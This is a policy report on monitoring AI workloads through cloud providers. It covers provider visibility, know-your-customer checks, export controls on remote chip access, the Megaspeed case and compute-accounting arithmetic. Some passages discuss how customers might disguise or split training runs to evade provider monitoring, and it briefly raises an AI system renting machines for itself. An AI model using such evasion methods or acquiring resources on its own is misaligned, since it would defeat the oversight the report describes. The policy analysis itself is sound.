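# Monitoring AI workloads on cloud providers: legal, contractual and technical feasibility

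## What cloud monitoring would look for and what a provider can see

Much of the world's AI runs on computers rented from compute providers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the market, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave specialise in the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. A workload is any job a customer runs on this hardware. Providers already monitor workloads to some extent because they have to bill correctly, replace failing machines and catch fraud. Under proposals for cloud monitoring, they would also look for dangerous or unlawful AI work and act on what they find.

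Most AI workloads are either training or inference. In training, software runs through a large body of data and adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Both consist of enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. One such operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.

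### Three things to look for

A monitoring scheme might look for very large training runs, customers legally barred from buying, or misuse of existing models. These leave different traces, so a scheme built to detect one can miss the others.

A customer can hardly hide a large training run from the company that owns the chips, though it may try to disguise what the job is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of early 2024, for about three months. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required reports above that level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule attaches any duty to inference.

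A barred customer's workload, by contrast, may look ordinary. The customer might be a terrorist organisation, a firm on the US Commerce Department's Entity List (a register of foreign parties under trade restrictions) or a front for a foreign military. The relevant evidence is who pays and who the payer is acting for, so every proposal of this kind includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Misuse of an existing model is the hardest activity to detect from outside. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. Such a user doesn't train a model, may not be on any list, and may need no more computing power than a busy software company. Most of the evidence is in the user's prompts and the model's responses.

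### What the provider sees at each layer of service

Everything a provider might look at is either usage metadata or content. Usage metadata is what the provider records to run and bill the service, such as the number of chips used, hours of use, network traffic and power consumption. Content is the customer's own data, including code, training data, model weights, prompts and outputs. How much of each the provider can see depends on the service it sells.

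| What the customer buys | What the provider sees by default | What only the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre space (the customer installs its own or leased chips) | Power and cooling the site uses, its network connections, who enters the building | What each chip is doing; all software and content |
| Bare machines | Number and type of chips, hours, power, traffic between machines and to the internet | The operating system and everything on it; readings from inside the chips are hard for the provider to get |
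| Virtual machines | The same, and in some cases how busy the chips' cores and memory are | Its operating system, code, training data, weights, prompts and outputs |
| Managed model service (the provider runs the model) | Account, model, volume of requests; prompts and outputs pass through the provider's own software | The rest of its application, its own users, what it does with the answers |
| Finished application, such as a chatbot | The user's account, inputs and outputs | The user's purposes, and anything done outside the application |

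Bare machines and virtual machines are both infrastructure services, in which the customer rents the machine and installs its own software. Virtual machines run on a hypervisor, software that splits a physical computer into several virtual ones and stays under the provider's control. On a bare machine, the provider still controls the network but has no hypervisor on the computer itself. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* likewise makes customers of its virtual machines responsible for the operating system and applications. On more packaged services, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform.

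A customer's data sits in the provider's chips, and someone who controls the hypervisor could often access it. Providers promise not to do so unless they need to keep the machines working or the law requires it, and hardware encryption can add a technical barrier. On a managed model service, the provider's software has to process the prompts, but the contract may still forbid staff from reading them or the company from keeping them.

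Papers on cloud monitoring classify AI services differently. Goemans and colleagues class managed models as "platform as a service", while Heim and colleagues call access to ready-made models "software as a service" and exclude it from their definition of a compute provider. Their case for regulating through the cloud, the best known, therefore concerns the layers at which providers do not normally read content, and its conclusions may not apply to chatbots and model services.

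Some of the metadata in those layers are more reliable than others. Customers can fake names, addresses and internet locations, but they can hardly fake the hardware they ordered or the hours they used it. Patterns of power use and network traffic fall in between, because customers can distort them, but doing so usually makes their computing slower or more expensive. Heim and colleagues based this account on the privacy policies of six providers, other public material and six interviews with commercial providers, the last of them in February 2024. That is limited evidence for claims about a whole industry, particularly about readings from inside the chips, which only some of the providers collected.

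Even crude metadata, such as records of internet traffic, can help a provider infer what a customer is running. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), machines that serve a model to the public constantly exchange data over the internet, while machines that train one mostly read data stored nearby.

### Four roles for a provider

Governments have long used private companies as intermediaries. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks have similar duties over suspicious transactions. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with four roles.

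Securing means protecting models, training data and machines from theft and sabotage. Large providers already do much of this with guards, access controls and firewalls. Heim and colleagues judge the usual measures sufficient against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

Record keeping means retaining selected usage data so that an investigator can later connect a model, or an accident, to a real company. Providers already do most of what this requires. In many cases the provider would keep the records and give them to the government only when it found a violation or received a legal order, though a regulator might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

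To verify a customer's declarations, the provider checks who the customer is, what kind of workload it is running and how much computation it has used, then compares the results with what the customer declared. The paper rates all of these checks as feasible or likely feasible for large customers. It also considers finer checks, such as which dataset was used in training or whether the developer ran a required safety test. The provider cannot make these finer checks today without looking at code or data.

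Enforcement means restricting access. Providers close accounts routinely, and they could also slow a job or hold it until the customer produces a permit. Stopping one model without interrupting the customer's other work is harder, because the provider does not know which model is running on which rented machine.

The paper's two negative conclusions, on detailed checks and on acting against a single model, both result from the limits on what a provider can see of a workload's content. These limits matter little for a scheme that looks for huge training runs or barred customers, but they are a serious problem for one that looks for misuse. The paper covers only a small number of corporate customers at the frontier of AI, and it does not claim to have solved this problem.

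### Why start with the cloud, and what escapes it

Computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are far harder to withhold. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note that nobody can acquire or run tens of thousands of advanced chips without being noticed, that the chips' number and use can be measured, and that a supplier can withhold them. Renting out computing power also has an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can withdraw access at any time, whereas an exporter loses control of the chips once they have shipped.

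Monitoring would also involve only a few companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. AWS, Microsoft and Google received 67% of business spending on cloud services of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Both figures are imperfect for a regulator's purposes, because ownership includes capacity that the companies keep for themselves and cloud spending includes much that is unrelated to AI.

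The main gap in cloud monitoring is the computing capacity that companies keep for themselves. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips for five leading developers in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, account for 2.9 million. The other 3.2 million or so belong to Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, which are all part of companies with large data centres. The estimates are loose (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but on any reading a large part of frontier AI has no independent cloud provider.

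Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use as if it were a customer's, so that a company could not avoid the rules by using its own hardware. They concede that the company would then be checking its own work and would have an incentive to report falsely, so they suggest outside inspection and protection for whistleblowers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) contrasts a cloud tenant, who must hide a training run from the owner of the hardware, with a developer that has its own data centre, controls all the software and has to deceive only an outside regulator. In the second case, the regulator would need tamper-proof measuring devices in the chips.

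The arrangements for renting and owning data centres are also changing. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced a venture with the investors Macquarie and GIC, which will own data centres built for Anthropic alone and lease them to it. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes early talks on leasing up to a gigawatt directly from a developer, as part of an effort to depend less on cloud providers. Arrangements like these could move a customer to the top row of the table, where the landlord sees little beyond the power and the network connections. SpaceX has moved in the other direction and now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

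Some dangerous work would go undetected even if every cloud provider monitored for it, because it uses relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. A compute threshold low enough to catch dangerous specialised models of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones.

### When computation moves from training to use

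Training thresholds assume that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. That assumption has weakened, because a model can now do better on a hard problem by computing for longer, through extended reasoning or many parallel attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten:

effective scale = scale of pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

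A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per task would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its own training stayed well below both legal thresholds. The rule has limits. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computation doesn't help, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

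In a June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why cloud providers matter when users can get more out of a model by spending more computing power on running it, an effect they call "inference gain". In one of their examples, a new way of combining repeated attempts made Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer that tests its model before release cannot foresee everything that a user with a large computing budget will get out of it, and once the model's weights are public, the developer cannot watch its use at all. If the user runs heavy inference on rented hardware, the provider may be the only outside party able to notice.

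They make this case hesitantly. They suggest that providers could check identities, inspect content automatically, or look for unusual surges in inference, and they think these methods work best in combination. For example, a surge together with a content filter warning might justify opening selected logs, unless the use fits the known business of a verified customer. They doubt that surges alone would reveal misuse. That doubt seems justified, since inference already used about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ord adds that inference, unlike training, can easily be spread across many sites. Ansari observes that identity checks designed for a few large customers with long jobs are poorly suited to large volumes of small automated requests, where monitoring also affects users' privacy more directly.

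Another objection is that the base model still limits capability, since the most striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. In that case, the developers of those models remain the better place for controls. Goemans and colleagues accept that such controls are still necessary, but argue that the capabilities available to everyone keep rising, and with them the number of people who could do serious harm.

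They write that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether governance through the cloud is commercially, technically and legally feasible. They list four hurdles: legal and contractual privacy duties, coordination between providers, the immaturity of confidential computing (hardware protection that stops even the provider from reading the data), and the extra computation, delay, storage and staff time involved in inspecting content.

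The hurdles arise at different stages, so a designer can tackle them in order. Checking identities and measuring computing use come first, because providers already hold most of the data and need not open any content. Overhead becomes a serious obstacle when a scheme starts to read prompts and outputs. Confidential computing comes next, since it may hide that content from the provider, or let a customer prove facts about a workload without revealing the rest. A provider may still have no right to use data it can technically see, so the designer has to establish what American and European law and the provider's own contracts allow before any data changes hands. Coordination among providers follows, because a customer can split its work among several of them, each of which sees only a harmless part. The last step is to decide how strong a signal must be before someone cuts a customer off.

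## Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Most other monitoring is of little use without this information. A provider can see that an account used a thousand chips for a month, but it can't tell from that figure whether the customer is a drug company or a front for a foreign military. Banks have run KYC checks for decades, and proposals for compute providers borrow heavily from banking practice.

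### The banking model

Since 2018, US banks have been subject to a four-part Treasury rule on customer due diligence. The bank must verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it and at least one person who runs it. The bank must work out what the account is for, which gives it a baseline for monitoring. It must then monitor the account, update its records, and report suspicious transactions to the government.

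*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted this model to rented computing power, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Under the proposed scheme, providers would gather information on large customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to refuse particular customers.

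The main difference from banking is that small customers would be exempt. Egan and Heim propose a threshold based on the total number of operations a customer performs, high enough to exempt everyone who is not building frontier models. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total by converting chip-hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

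A customer crosses a threshold on total compute only after doing much of the work, so a provider that waited until then would be checking a customer whose model was nearly finished. In practice, the provider would have to look at the size of the order and check anyone who could plausibly reach the threshold. Egan and Heim also leave inference out of the scheme's scope. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that users can get much more out of a finished model by running it for longer.

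They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argue that American providers would lose market share, that China would turn to its own chips and other suppliers, and that Americans would give up the control they keep by renting rather than selling. They would instead restrict Entity List companies' access to large amounts of computing power.

### From the registered name to the real user

The provider first checks the customer's legal identity. For a company, this means obtaining its registration from an official register, confirming that the person signing is authorized to act for it, comparing the name on the payment with the name on the account, and screening all the names against sanctions and export-control lists. Egan and Heim add that requiring a genuine legal entity also guards against an AI system acting on its own, which might try to rent machines for itself. These checks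 stop crude impostors but not shell companies, whose papers are genuine.

The provider therefore has to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. It traces the shareholdings up through each level of ownership and multiplies the percentages. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% interest, which is above the threshold that banks use. Someone can also control the customer without holding shares, for example through a right to appoint directors or an agreement with a nominee who holds shares on their behalf. These arrangements rarely appear in a public register, so the provider has to ask the customer and judge the answer.

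Finding the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is a separate task from finding individual owners. A subsidiary of a large listed group may have no individual owner above 25%, but it does have a parent with a headquarters. Conversely, a few people living in China could own a Singapore company outright, with no Chinese company above it. A scheme that makes only one of these checks will miss such cases. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, describes two companies with Chinese parents that would have passed a check based only on address, because their addresses were American. One is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia, and the other changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent.

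A cloud provider's customer often isn't the end user. A reseller buys cloud services and sells them on. A smaller GPU cloud, or neocloud, may rent space in someone else's data centre, install its own chips and rent those out to its own customers. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips by renting through cloud providers and third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. A provider at the top of such a chain can check the end users itself, require the middleman by contract to check them and report their names, or prohibit resale. Reporting names is the commercially awkward option, because the customer list is what a reseller least wants its supplier to see.

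The customer next declares what it will run, on how many chips, for how long and for whom. A provider can judge whether this is plausible (a small game studio has little reason to order five thousand H100s) but can't confirm it from paperwork. The declaration still gives the provider something to compare with later measurements, and a false one is clear grounds for ending the contract.

Customer information soon goes out of date, so the provider has to repeat the checks. Sensible triggers include a jump in use, a new owner, a new source of payment, the start of resale and any update to the official lists. The provider should also add up the use of accounts that share an owner, because a customer can stay below any threshold by opening several accounts. If a customer spreads its work over several providers, none of them can calculate its total use alone.

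### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued an opinion that cloud computing services were outside the rules, because a company that provides computing capacity to a foreign customer sends it no controlled item. BIS confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

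The 2009 opinion that made it lawful to rent out chips through the cloud was a technical point until October 2022, when the United States stopped the export of its best AI chips to China. It then became a large gap in the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), through a Chinese intermediary, on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Reuters found the deal in public tender documents, along with those of other Chinese organisations seeking similar access. Amazon replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, which is very likely true given the 2009 opinion.

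The Shenzhen case is a problem for every scheme with a threshold. At AWS's prices of the time, $28,000 bought a few thousand chip-hours, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of millions. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered the purchase, arguably rightly, because so little computing power poses little strategic risk. But to keep particular organisations out altogether, the provider also has to check small accounts and find out who an intermediary is buying for.

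In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers of infrastructure services to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule had no minimum size and included free trials. Providers would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer's business with them could result in training a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity.

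In December 2024, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), by the consultancy The Asia Group, still called the draft rules "proposed". It listed an update to them before the end of the year as one of the last moves the Biden administration might try. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the training reports depended. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they could have gone ahead without the reports, but no final rule appears to have followed.

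KYC duties returned in January 2026 through a rule on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. It also attached a KYC condition to these licences, which covers who may use the chips after they are sold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the decision to sell China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100, creates "ambiguity and enforcement challenges". It is odd to allow these sales while tightening control of rentals, since the United States can still switch off a chip that is rented but not one that has been sold.

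Congress was meanwhile considering a bill that addressed the 2009 opinion directly. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau power to regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. A Senate version, S. 3519, had sponsors from both parties, but the Act still needed a Senate vote and the President's signature when Mondaq published *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It appears to need both still, because Wiley's account of the law in November 2026 treats the 2009 position as narrowed but partly in force, which would make little sense if the Act had become law.

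### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that is both a tenant and a provider, prompted the US government to act. Megaspeed rents space in data centres, fills it with Nvidia chips and sells remote access to them, including to customers in China. In the bureau's long-standing view, remote access for Chinese customers was generally lawful. The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed physically diverted chips into China, which would violate export controls. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and nobody has proved the allegation in public.

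Megaspeed's ownership should have attracted questions from the start. The company emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave Megaspeed a sought-after endorsement within four days of its founding. That left little time to trace its beneficial owners through several countries. The same article reports that Megaspeed later bought more from Nvidia than anyone else in Southeast Asia.

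Megaspeed's later growth gave its supplier another chance to check the customer. The Associated Press (2026) cites Singapore corporate records showing that Megaspeed's assets rose about ninetyfold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, while revenue went from nothing to $294 million. Fast growth is normal for a company that rents out AI chips, and doesn't prove wrongdoing. But a supplier that re-checks customers as their orders grow would want to know where the money came from and who was using several billion dollars' worth of hardware.

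Outsiders did most of the investigating. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) used corporate and trade data to examine the company, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, also used corporate records to connect the company with past Chinese state investment. A diligent supplier could have found this evidence, but it was inconclusive, and the supplier would have had to decide what to do about an owner who might have a connection that mattered.

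Two data-centre companies moved to drop Megaspeed as a customer after the US government began investigating it. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026. In November the United States put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List. DayOne then told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to run more than ten thousand H100s. DayOne's stock-market listing was also at stake, because investors wanted it to end every link to Megaspeed.

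### The rule of 19 November 2026

By then the wider scandal also involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because of his reported relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, without a prior comment period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains the reasoning, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the operative terms. The official text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

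| Element | Terms of the rule |
|---|---|
| Act that needs a licence | Exporting advanced AI chips or servers, re-exporting them, or transferring them within a foreign country, for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to the customers below |
| Customers | Companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) |
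| Volume | More than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across "linked data centers" |
| State of mind | "Knowledge" that the chips are for this use |
| Later changes | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence if the data centre starts such a service after the chips have arrived |
| Existing services | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "future export restrictions" |
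| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems |
| Licence decisions | Case by case |
| Public comments | Until 19 January 2027 |

The bureau still controls only the chips and has not declared that renting out computing power is an export, but it now attaches a condition about who will use the chips remotely. An operator in Malaysia that needs American chips now and more next year therefore has a strong reason to learn who its customers are. This is also why the penalty for operators that already serve Chinese companies and miss the deadline is a threat to their future supply of chips.

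TPP measures how fast a chip can work. It is roughly the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Egan and Heim's threshold would count the operations a customer had performed, whereas this one counts the computing capacity available to the customer. Capacity is much easier to use for KYC, since both sides know it when they sign the contract. The drawback is that renting 800 chips for an afternoon counts the same as renting them for a year, unless the licensing officers choose to treat the two differently.

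Operators cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because "linked" data centres are counted together. Data centres are linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. On a broad reading, that describes the ordinary design of a large cloud. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether the bureau could add them together, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Suppose an operator gives Chinese-owned companies 5 million TPP in each of three cities. It needs no licence under this provision if the sites run independently, but it does if they share work as a single system, because the total is then 15 million. It is safest to add up all customers from the listed countries, not just the largest.

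Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. Avoiding the question of who is behind a tenant therefore does not protect an operator. An operator that asked properly, kept the answers and was deceived is in a much better position, so its KYC file is also its legal defence. The bureau expects "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

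The licence test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the due diligence duty also covers ownership and control. A Singapore company with a Singapore parent and Chinese shareholders passes the headquarters test on paper. An operator that finds those shareholders presumably has to treat them as a warning that the real head office may be elsewhere, and ask where the directors work and who gives them instructions. How much it must investigate is one of the more useful questions to raise in the comment period.

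The rule also separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. This requirement applies whoever the final customers are, with an exception for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files reports. The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia over local firms such as DayOne. It also means that licensing officers review fewer of the American companies' shipments, so more depends on the companies' own checks.

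The new restriction's main omission is data centres inside the United States. The bureau describes it as a restriction on shipments to *overseas* data centres, and sending a chip from California to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. On that reading, a Chinese university that rents machines in the United States is in much the same position as Shenzhen University was in 2024. The Remote Access Security Act is aimed at this case. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the Act would bring some foreign access to computers in the United States under export control, and that implementing it would require more KYC-style checks.

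### How an operator could recognise a recommender system

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, posts or videos to show each user. The bureau exempts commercial ones because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. It names online retailers and social media companies as typical users. In Southeast Asia, such customers include Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose demand has helped drive the region's data-centre boom. Both also build large language models, so the operator has to know what the customer is doing as well as who the customer is. On an infrastructure service, it normally can't see what the customer is doing.

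The cheapest option is a signed declaration that the chips will run only recommenders. This offers some assurance, since a company with business in the West has a lot to lose from a false statement. But the customer has a motive to mislead, and can load a different program onto the same machines in minutes. Technical signals might help distinguish recommenders from language models, but their reliability is limited because some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models.

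Operators could get better evidence than a declaration by reserving a separate group of machines for recommendation workloads and blocking any other use, running the software themselves as a managed service, or sending in an auditor who is allowed to look at the code. Each of these options gives the operator or its auditor a view of one of the customer's most valuable trade secrets.

The exemption is harder to apply when a customer has mixed uses. Suppose a retailer rents 30 million TPP and uses 20 million for recommendations and 10 million for other AI work. If the exempt recommendation work doesn't count towards the threshold, the retailer is below it. If the retailer then moves 3 million from recommendations to training a chatbot, 13 million counts and the operator needs a licence, even though the contract, hardware and invoice are the same. To notice the change, the operator would have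 to measure job types continuously, which goes well beyond a KYC check. Without that measurement, the exemption will probably depend on trust and occasional audits.

### First reactions

Lawyers have been more troubled by what the bureau wrote about past deployments than by the new duties. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion. If the bureau now believes that some of those arrangements were unlawful, a licence by February protects only an operator's future business. An operator that reviews its old customer files to comply may also be gathering evidence that could be used against it.

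According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This surprised export-control specialists. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's origin may matter because the bureau will have to interpret "linked", "significant" and "recommender", words it did not choose, in hundreds of particular cases.

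*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts* reports that data-centre owners have begun to look harder at their tenants since the rule appeared. DayOne promised its banks that it would remove Speedmatrix within 90 days, the same period that the government has given operators to obtain a licence. Banks are becoming enforcers too. After the Bridge affair, American lenders to the company's Malaysian site tightened their loan documents to protect themselves if tenants violate US law. A lender can ask for an ownership chart before it pays out, and a borrower who needs the money will usually supply one. Lenders' checks may therefore be among the more effective parts of the system, though they do little about small tenants on whom no loan depends.

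### Privacy, cost and the number of people to check

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in 2024 that KYC duties would clash with privacy regimes and burden providers. Both objections are reasonable against a scheme like the one the Commerce Department drafted that year. To identify its foreign customers, a provider would have had to establish the nationality of all its customers, including those on free trials. It would have collected and stored the details of many people who posed no risk, and those details could have been stolen. A provider with European customers would also have had to reconcile an American duty to collect personal data with European law, which doesn't accept a foreign government's order as a sufficient reason by itself for collecting it.

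Egan and Heim's proposal, written a year earlier, contains a reply. They argue that controls on cloud use need not sacrifice privacy, because providers already know how much computing power each customer uses. But a provider has no reason to hold a shareholder's passport until someone requires it to check ownership. Their threshold is a better answer, because very few customers rent hundreds or thousands of advanced chips at a time. Nearly all of these customers are companies, most negotiate a contract with the provider's sales staff anyway, and the personal data involved are those of a handful of owners and directors. A KYC check costs little compared with their bill for the chips.

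Some of the burden remains even then. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a client note from another law firm, expects providers that serve foreign users to need enhanced due diligence, customer verification and records for each transaction. A large provider such as AWS already has a compliance department that can do this, but a neocloud with fifty employees may not, and a customer with something to hide would prefer the smaller provider. American Action Forum, in *AI Export Controls*, accepts that restricting remote access would probably slow adversaries down, but expects it to limit innovation in the United States too.

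Most of this dispute depends on where the threshold is set. At 750 H100s, the checks cover few companies and the privacy objection is weak, but they miss customers like Shenzhen University. A scheme meant to stop such customers has to check millions of small accounts, and then the Foundation's objection is hard to answer. One possible compromise is to screen every account automatically against the official lists, which needs little more than a name, and to require ownership charts and declarations of use only for large orders and for resellers of any size. The university's intermediary would then have had to say for whom it was buying.

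## Measuring computing use and recognising training runs

A provider that knows who its customer is can add up the customer's computing use in chip-hours or FLOP, which is called compute accounting. It can also infer from signals such as power draw whether a job is training, inference or something other than AI, which is called workload classification. Accounting needs little more than the invoices, but classification needs readings from the machines. Until 2026, hardly anyone had tested classification against a customer who was trying to defeat it.

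### From chip-hours to FLOP

The sum behind compute accounting is short:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. In large training runs, utilisation is often only 30 to 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours because it bills for them, and it can look up the peak speed, but it has to assume or measure utilisation.

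The volume threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for its own cluster, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the standard version of the chip. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Ordinary training doesn't use it, and without it the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 990 by the bit length, 16, gives about 15,800 TPP per chip.

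An easy mistake is to use the larger number on the specification sheet, which gives 380 chips. Nvidia also sells a slower H100 on a plug-in card, with about 12,100 TPP, and it takes 990 of those to reach the threshold.

A customer just below the American threshold, with 760 of the standard chips, could do 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at peak. At 40% utilisation, the chips would do 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would have to run without interruption for 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

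The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so at the lower precision it performs twice as many operations in the same time. Its TPP is the same at both precisions, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves.

| Number format | Peak speed at 12 million TPP (operations per second) | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 days |
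| 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 193 days |
| 4-bit, on newer chips that double their speed again | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |

The lower rows are optimistic, since developers who train in short formats usually keep some steps in a longer one. But the provider normally can't see which format a customer uses. To catch every customer that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, it has to assume 8-bit numbers and full peak speed, which would put the 760 chips over the threshold in 77 days. A customer with the same invoice could therefore take anywhere from 77 to 386 days to reach it.

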